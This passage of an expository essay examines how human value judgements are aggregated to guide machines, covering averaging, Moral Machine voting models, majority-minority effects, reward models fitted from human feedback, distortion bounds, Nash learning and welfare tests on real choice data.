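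But coherence alone is a poor reason to trust a value function. Each household member is coherent, so the household would be too if one member dictated its choices, even if that member were mistaken. Suppose the correct discount factor is 0.7, so that a benefit two periods away should have a weight of 0.49. The average weight is 0.53, which is much closer than either member's 0.81 or 0.25, although only the average is incoherent. Ten periods away, the correct weight is 0.03 and the average is 0.17, about six times too high and further off than the impatient member's 0.001. The members' errors cancel when their discount factors are averaged, but not when their weights for distant benefits are averaged, because compounding enlarges the patient member's error far more than the impatient member's. In this case, averaging the discount factors would be both coherent and correct.

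## Averaging human judgements to guide machines

Engineers already combine many people's value functions to guide machines, sometimes by averaging them and sometimes through training methods that aggregate them without an explicit rule. The voting system that Noothigattu and colleagues built from Moral Machine data is the clearest example of averaging. It models each visitor's score for an outcome as a weighted sum of the outcome's features plus a random error, which allows for the visitor's inconsistency. Suppose a visitor gives each child saved a weight of 1 and each adult a weight of 0.6. Before the errors are added, saving two adults scores 1.2 and saving one child scores 1. If the difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts that this visitor will save the adults about 58 per cent of the time.

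The model with the averaged weights agreed with the individual models taken together about 98 per cent of the time in dilemmas with two options, and about 95 per cent of the time in dilemmas with ten. Merging therefore lost very little, though this comparison checks the average only against the models that went into it.

Those models were rough. Visitors had made an average of only about 14 comparisons each, fewer than the 20 types of character that appear in the dilemmas. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, fitted similar models to 200 of the more active visitors, who had made 69 comparisons on average. The models predicted only 60 per cent of the choices held back for testing. On a measure that penalises confident mistakes, they scored 1.005, worse than the 0.693 for always answering "50 per cent".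 This inaccuracy is a good reason to average. If a visitor's weights are wrong mostly because 14 comparisons are too few, the errors should largely cancel over a million visitors.

### A majority and a minority

When the visitors disagree, averaging their judgements can underrepresent the minority. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton consider a population of two groups, each with uniform preferences. They prove that the minority gets its way in a smaller share of disagreements than its share of the population, and that this shortfall grows as the groups disagree more.

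The table shows the size of the effect in a case with two features, measured by how many of the disputes the minority wins. It assumes that the groups' weights have the same overall size and that comparisons between options are equally likely to point in any direction.

| Minority's share of the population | Groups disagree on 1/6 of comparisons | On 1/2 | On 5/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.7% | 7.0% | 2.3% |
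| 30% | 29.6% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 39.8% | 37.4% | 25.5% |

The outcome is nearly proportional when the groups mostly agree. When they are nearly opposed, the minority's weights mainly cancel part of the majority's, so the average points in the majority's direction. If they are exact opposites, a minority of 40 per cent gets nothing.

Misreporting makes this worse. If each group can report any weights of the same overall size, the majority can always tilt its report away from the minority just enough to cancel the minority's pull, because the majority's report counts for more. Feffer and colleagues conclude that whenever the two sides reach an equilibrium, the majority wins every dispute. With two features and a minority of 30 per cent, there is no equilibrium when the groups disagree on more than about 86 per cent of comparisons. In that case, if the majority tilts far enough away,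 the minority does better by pulling the average round from the other side, and the majority then has to tilt back.

One alternative is random dictatorship, which draws lots to decide whose preferences count, so nobody has a reason to lie about their own. A minority of 30 per cent then wins 30 per cent of disputes. Later tests on Moral Machine data show that the rule can perform badly.

### Consensus by minimising distance

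Taking a mean is one way to choose the single value system closest to everybody's. In *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) compute a consensus by minimising its distance from the individual value systems, and show that the measure of distance determines the kind of consensus. They applied the method to the European Values Study and to a public consultation.

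Suppose five people say how much weight, out of 100, a machine should give to privacy, and their answers are 0, 10, 20, 30 and 90.

| What the consensus minimises | Consensus | Consensus if the highest answer is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of distances | 20 | 20 |
| Sum of squared distances | 30 | 32 |
| Sum of cubed distances | 38 | 42 |
| Largest distance | 45 | 50 |

As with the office temperatures, the first row is the median and the second is the mean. Lera-Leri and colleagues describe the method as ranging from a utilitarian principle, which minimises the total distance from the consensus, to an egalitarian one, which minimises the largest distance. The person who said 90 is 70 points from the utilitarian consensus, while nobody is more than 45 points from the egalitarian one.

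The egalitarian end makes sense if the person who answered 90 really cares more about privacy than the others do. If the 90 is a typing error, the egalitarian end is the worst choice, because only two of the five answers determine the result and one of them is wrong. So the choice of distance depends on whether we are trying to reach a compromise or pool evidence.

### Training from human feedback

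The systems above use an explicit aggregation rule, whereas most language models learn from human feedback. The model writes several answers to a question, and annotators compare them in pairs. Engineers fit a reward model to these comparisons, then train the language model on the reward model's scores, with a penalty for drifting from its original behavior.

The aggregation happens when the engineers fit the reward model. The standard approach assumes that an answer with score *r*(*y*) beats one with score *r*(*z*) with probability σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)). This is called the Bradley-Terry model. Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of 2 points gives 88 per cent. The engineers choose the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable, which means minimising the sum, over all comparisons, of

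log(1 + e^(−(winner's score − loser's score)))

Halpern and colleagues explain that when annotators disagree, a model trained this way ranks answers by Borda count, here meaning the share of comparisons an answer wins against a randomly drawn rival. This holds if the comparisons cover every pair of answers and the model can give each answer any score.

The proof is short. Raising the score of answer *y* slightly reduces the penalty on the comparisons it won and increases the penalty on those it lost. At the minimum, the two effects balance, which happens when *y*'s predicted share of wins equals its actual share:

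actual share won by *y* = average over rivals *z* of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*))

The right-hand side depends on *y* only through *r*(*y*), and it rises as *r*(*y*) rises. An answer with a larger share of wins must therefore have a higher score.

For example, suppose 60 annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, C, A.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
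| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although most annotators prefer A to it. The best-fitting scores are about 0 for A, 0.3 for B and −1.2 for C, so the model predicts that B will beat A 58 per cent of the time and C 82 per cent. Both predictions are far off, but their average is 70 per cent, which matches the share of comparisons B actually wins.

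Fitting one set of scores to the annotators' choices is defensible if those choices are all evidence about one standard. When the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted scores recover the true ones given enough data. If the annotators want different things, the fitted scores are a compromise that favours broadly acceptable answers over ones that people either love or hate. Halpern and colleagues mention the old complaint that this rewards blandness.

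Developers often reduce each set of conflicting choices to a majority verdict before fitting the reward model, which can change the rule for combining judgements. The fitted scores then follow the Copeland rule, ranking answers by how many rivals they beat in majority votes. In the example, A comes first because it beats both B and C by majority.

### Near-duplicate answers

An answer's Borda count depends on which other answers it is compared with, and so on what the language model happens to write. Suppose the model also writes three paraphrases of B, and annotators choose at random between any two versions of B. B now wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with A, all of those with C and half of those with its paraphrases, an average of 58 per cent. A still wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with every other answer, so it overtakes B even though no annotator's opinion has changed.

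Language models write many paraphrases of their most likely answers, so this problem is harder to avoid in training than in an election. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia and co-authors that weights each answer according to how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other. B and its paraphrases then share roughly the weight of one answer. If A, B's group and C have equal weights, and each answer counts as tying with itself, B wins about 63 per cent and A 57 per cent, so B is ahead again.

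The repair works if people's preferences change only gradually as the wording changes. It also requires a measure of similarity between answers. Two medical answers that differ only by the word "not" may count as similar under a measure based on wording, so someone still has to decide which differences matter.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

The Borda result assumes that each answer can have its own score. Real reward models must score answers they have never seen, so they compute every score from the same limited set of parameters. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that this can break even the unanimity condition, so that the fitted model scores one answer below another even though every annotator prefers it. Their result covers reward models that add up weighted features of an answer and are fitted with the standard loss or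 many similar ones.

A simplified example by Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, shows how this happens. It needs only one annotator. Suppose she scores answers by adding 0.1 times their level of detail to their accuracy:

| | Detail | Accuracy | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Answer 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer 3 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

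She prefers answer 3 to answer 2. Suppose we fit a reward model whose two squared weights must sum to one. Two of the three comparisons involve a large difference in detail, while the differences in accuracy are tiny. The best fit therefore puts almost all the weight on detail, at about 1 to 0.004, and ranks answer 2 above answer 3. It gets this comparison wrong, where the answers differ little, but assigns a higher probability to her choices in the other two.

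With several annotators, nobody has to impose a limit on the weights. If some annotators prefer answer 1 to answer 2 and others prefer the reverse, a large gap between the scores in either direction incurs a heavy penalty because it contradicts some of the annotators. Disagreement on some comparisons therefore limits how large the weights can be, even for comparisons on which the annotators agree.

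Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the problem can still occur with more flexible reward models. It can occur when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, and when it comes from a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, for some limit on the size of its parameters. Three voters and two features are enough in both cases. Their construction uses 8 answers for polynomials of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. These are existence proofs with carefully placed answers, so we can't infer from them how often a trained reward model overrules its annotators.

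Thousands of annotators rarely agree perfectly. Hollender and Kraiczy think the condition matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. If the condition fails in that case, an answer can be less helpful and more toxic than another and still earn a higher reward.

Changing the data helps more than changing the model, at least in theory. If comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly, and every pair of answers is equally far apart, models that add up weighted features always respect unanimity, as long as at least two voters differ. Each voter's total penalty then depends only on the size of the fitted weights and the angle between them and the voter's own weights. If the fitted weights went against a direction that every voter likes, turning them towards it could bring them closer to every voter's weights and so reduce every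 penalty. If the distances vary, unanimity can fail even when the directions are evenly covered. Engineers can equalise the distances by rescaling, but covering the directions evenly may mean reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones.

Even with perfectly even data, the fitted model may go against the majority on some comparisons when another set of weights would match it on all of them. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always a fault. If 51 per cent of the votes favour one set of weights and 49 per cent favour another, following the majority on every comparison means adopting the first set entirely, and a shift of 2 per cent of the votes would mean adopting the second instead. Many people would prefer something in between.

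### What comparisons leave out

A comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not by how much. Suppose four-fifths of annotators think answer A is half a point better than answer B, and the remaining fifth think A is 5 points worse. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the larger group chooses A 62 per cent of the time and the smaller group less than 1 per cent of the time, so A wins almost exactly half of all comparisons. We would see the same result if everyone were indifferent. But by the annotators' scores, A is 0.6 points worse on average.

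Distortion measures how much value this can lose. It is the best achievable average score divided by the average score of the answer a rule selects, in the worst case over all scores consistent with the comparisons. Suppose 51 people score A at 0.02 and B at 0.01, while 49 score A at 0 and B at 1. If people always choose the answer they score higher, A wins by 51 to 49. A's average score is about 0.01 and B's is about 0.5, so the ratio is nearly 50.

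In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out bounds for people whose scores lie between 0 and 1 and who choose with some noise. Let η measure how precisely they choose, so that a gap of *d* between two answers gives odds of e^(η*d*). For large η, Halpern and colleagues report these worst cases:

| Method | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Choosing the answer with the highest fitted reward | between about η and a multiple of η² |
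| Any rule that uses one comparison per annotator | at least about η/2 |
| Nash learning | at most about η/2 |

More precise choices allow a greater loss because they carry less information about how strongly people prefer one option to another. If people often hesitate between close options and rarely between distant ones, the frequency of their choices reveals something about the gap in value. Someone who always picks the better option does so whether the gap is 0.01 or 1, so their choices don't show its size.

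The table leaves out the penalty for drift. Gölz and colleagues found that with the penalty included, the distortion of ordinary training can grow exponentially with η or have no limit, depending on which pairs annotators compare.

We can reduce the loss by asking better questions. According to Halpern and colleagues, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one is enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population, under fairly mild assumptions about how those preferences are structured. Designers could then combine the preferences using any rule they liked, including one that protects the worst off. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

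### Nash learning and its limits

Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use scores. It looks for a policy, or way of choosing answers, whose answers people prefer at least half the time on average when compared with those of any other policy. If one answer wins a majority against every other, the policy always gives that answer. If the majorities form a cycle, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, it chooses randomly among several answers. Social choice theorists have known about such mixtures since the 1960s and call them maximal lotteries.

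In the nine landowners' circle, A beat B by 3 votes, B beat D by 5 and D beat A by 1. The maximal lottery chooses A with probability 5/9, D with probability 3/9 and B with probability 1/9. Against A, for example, the lottery's expected gain from drawing D (3/9 × 1 vote) equals its expected loss from drawing B (1/9 × 3 votes).

This lottery also shows that the method doesn't account for the strength of people's preferences. It favours A, which most of the nine people scored very low, and gives B the smallest chance, so its expected total is about 46 points, compared with 55 for B. Nash learning achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion, and this guarantee still holds when drift is penalised, provided we compare it with policies that drift no further. But that minimum distortion still grows with η, because the method uses the same comparisons as ordinary training, which don't record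 how strong each preference is. In the case of 51 people against 49, it would choose A every time.

Maximal lotteries don't change when we add exact copies of an answer, but even tiny differences between near-copies can affect them. A language model can also give far too many answers for anyone to calculate the lottery directly, so developers approximate it by training a model against its own earlier versions.

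### Tests on four kinds of decision

Worst cases may be rare, so Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how much value some of these rules lose on real choices. They used data on people's choices about who should receive a kidney, which charities should receive surplus food, which of two language model responses is better, and whom a self-driving car should spare. They fitted a weighted sum of features to each person's choices and treated that sum as the person's true value function. They defined a person's welfare as the average gain, measured by that person's own function, over choosing between the options by coin toss.

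In each data set, choosing the option with the higher average score in every case gives the highest total welfare that any system could achieve. The last column shows the share of that maximum that random dictatorship loses.

| | Comparisons per person | Choices predicted correctly | Average majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 480 | 88% | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Model responses | 57 | 75% | 0.60 | 26.0% |
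| Food | 45 | 80% | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Self-driving cars | 69 | 60% | 0.41 | 41.8% |

A margin of 0.66 corresponds to a split of 83 to 17, and a margin of 0.41 to roughly 70 to 30. The loss rises as the margin falls. If 60 people gain 1 point from one option and 40 gain 1 point from the other, choosing the first beats a coin toss by 10 points. Random dictatorship, which lets a randomly drawn person decide, selects the first option 60 per cent of the time and beats a coin toss by only 2 points, losing 80 per cent of the possible gain. In general, random dictatorship keeps a share of the gain equal to the margin if everyone's stakes are equal. The actual losses are smaller than this formula implies, probably because people agree more when more is at stake.

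The figures are also relevant to ordinary training. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if the training questions resemble those in use, a model fitted to everyone's pooled comparisons has the same expected effect on each person as picking an annotator at random for each question and copying their choice. This follows from the same balance between actual and predicted wins as the Borda result, and it applies when the model samples answers according to its fitted probabilities instead of always giving the top-scoring one. If annotators never hesitate and the same mix of annotators answers every question, the result is exactly a random dictatorship. If they do hesitate, an annotator can gain influence by answering as though their preferences were stronger than they are.

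The welfare-maximising system also left some of the 2,387 people who judged model responses worse off than coin tosses would have, as did pooled training and random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore also maximised total welfare subject to a minimum for each person, which amounts to giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. This protected everybody, but total welfare fell as the minimum rose. A small number of people with unusual preferences accounted for most of the loss.

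The method makes the welfare figures less certain than they look, for two reasons. First, people who choose more consistently get larger fitted scores, so they count for more in the total. That is reasonable for pooling evidence, but harder to justify when the people are parties to a compromise. Second, where the fitted models predict badly, as they do for self-driving cars, fitting errors may make people look more divided than they are, which would exaggerate the loss from random dictatorship.

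All the welfare and distortion figures measure how closely a system follows the people who judged the options, not whether those people were right. The kidney study, for example, described patients partly by their weekly working hours. If every participant wrongly thought that people who work longer hours deserve a kidney more, a system would have to reproduce this mistake perfectly to have no welfare loss. The data reveal one sort of error, inconsistency, without an outside standard. About a quarter of the kidney comparisons repeated a question that the same person had already answered, and people contradicted themselves on 6.9 per cent of these. But repeated questions cannot detect a mistake that a person makes consistently, such as always favouring patients who work longer hours.
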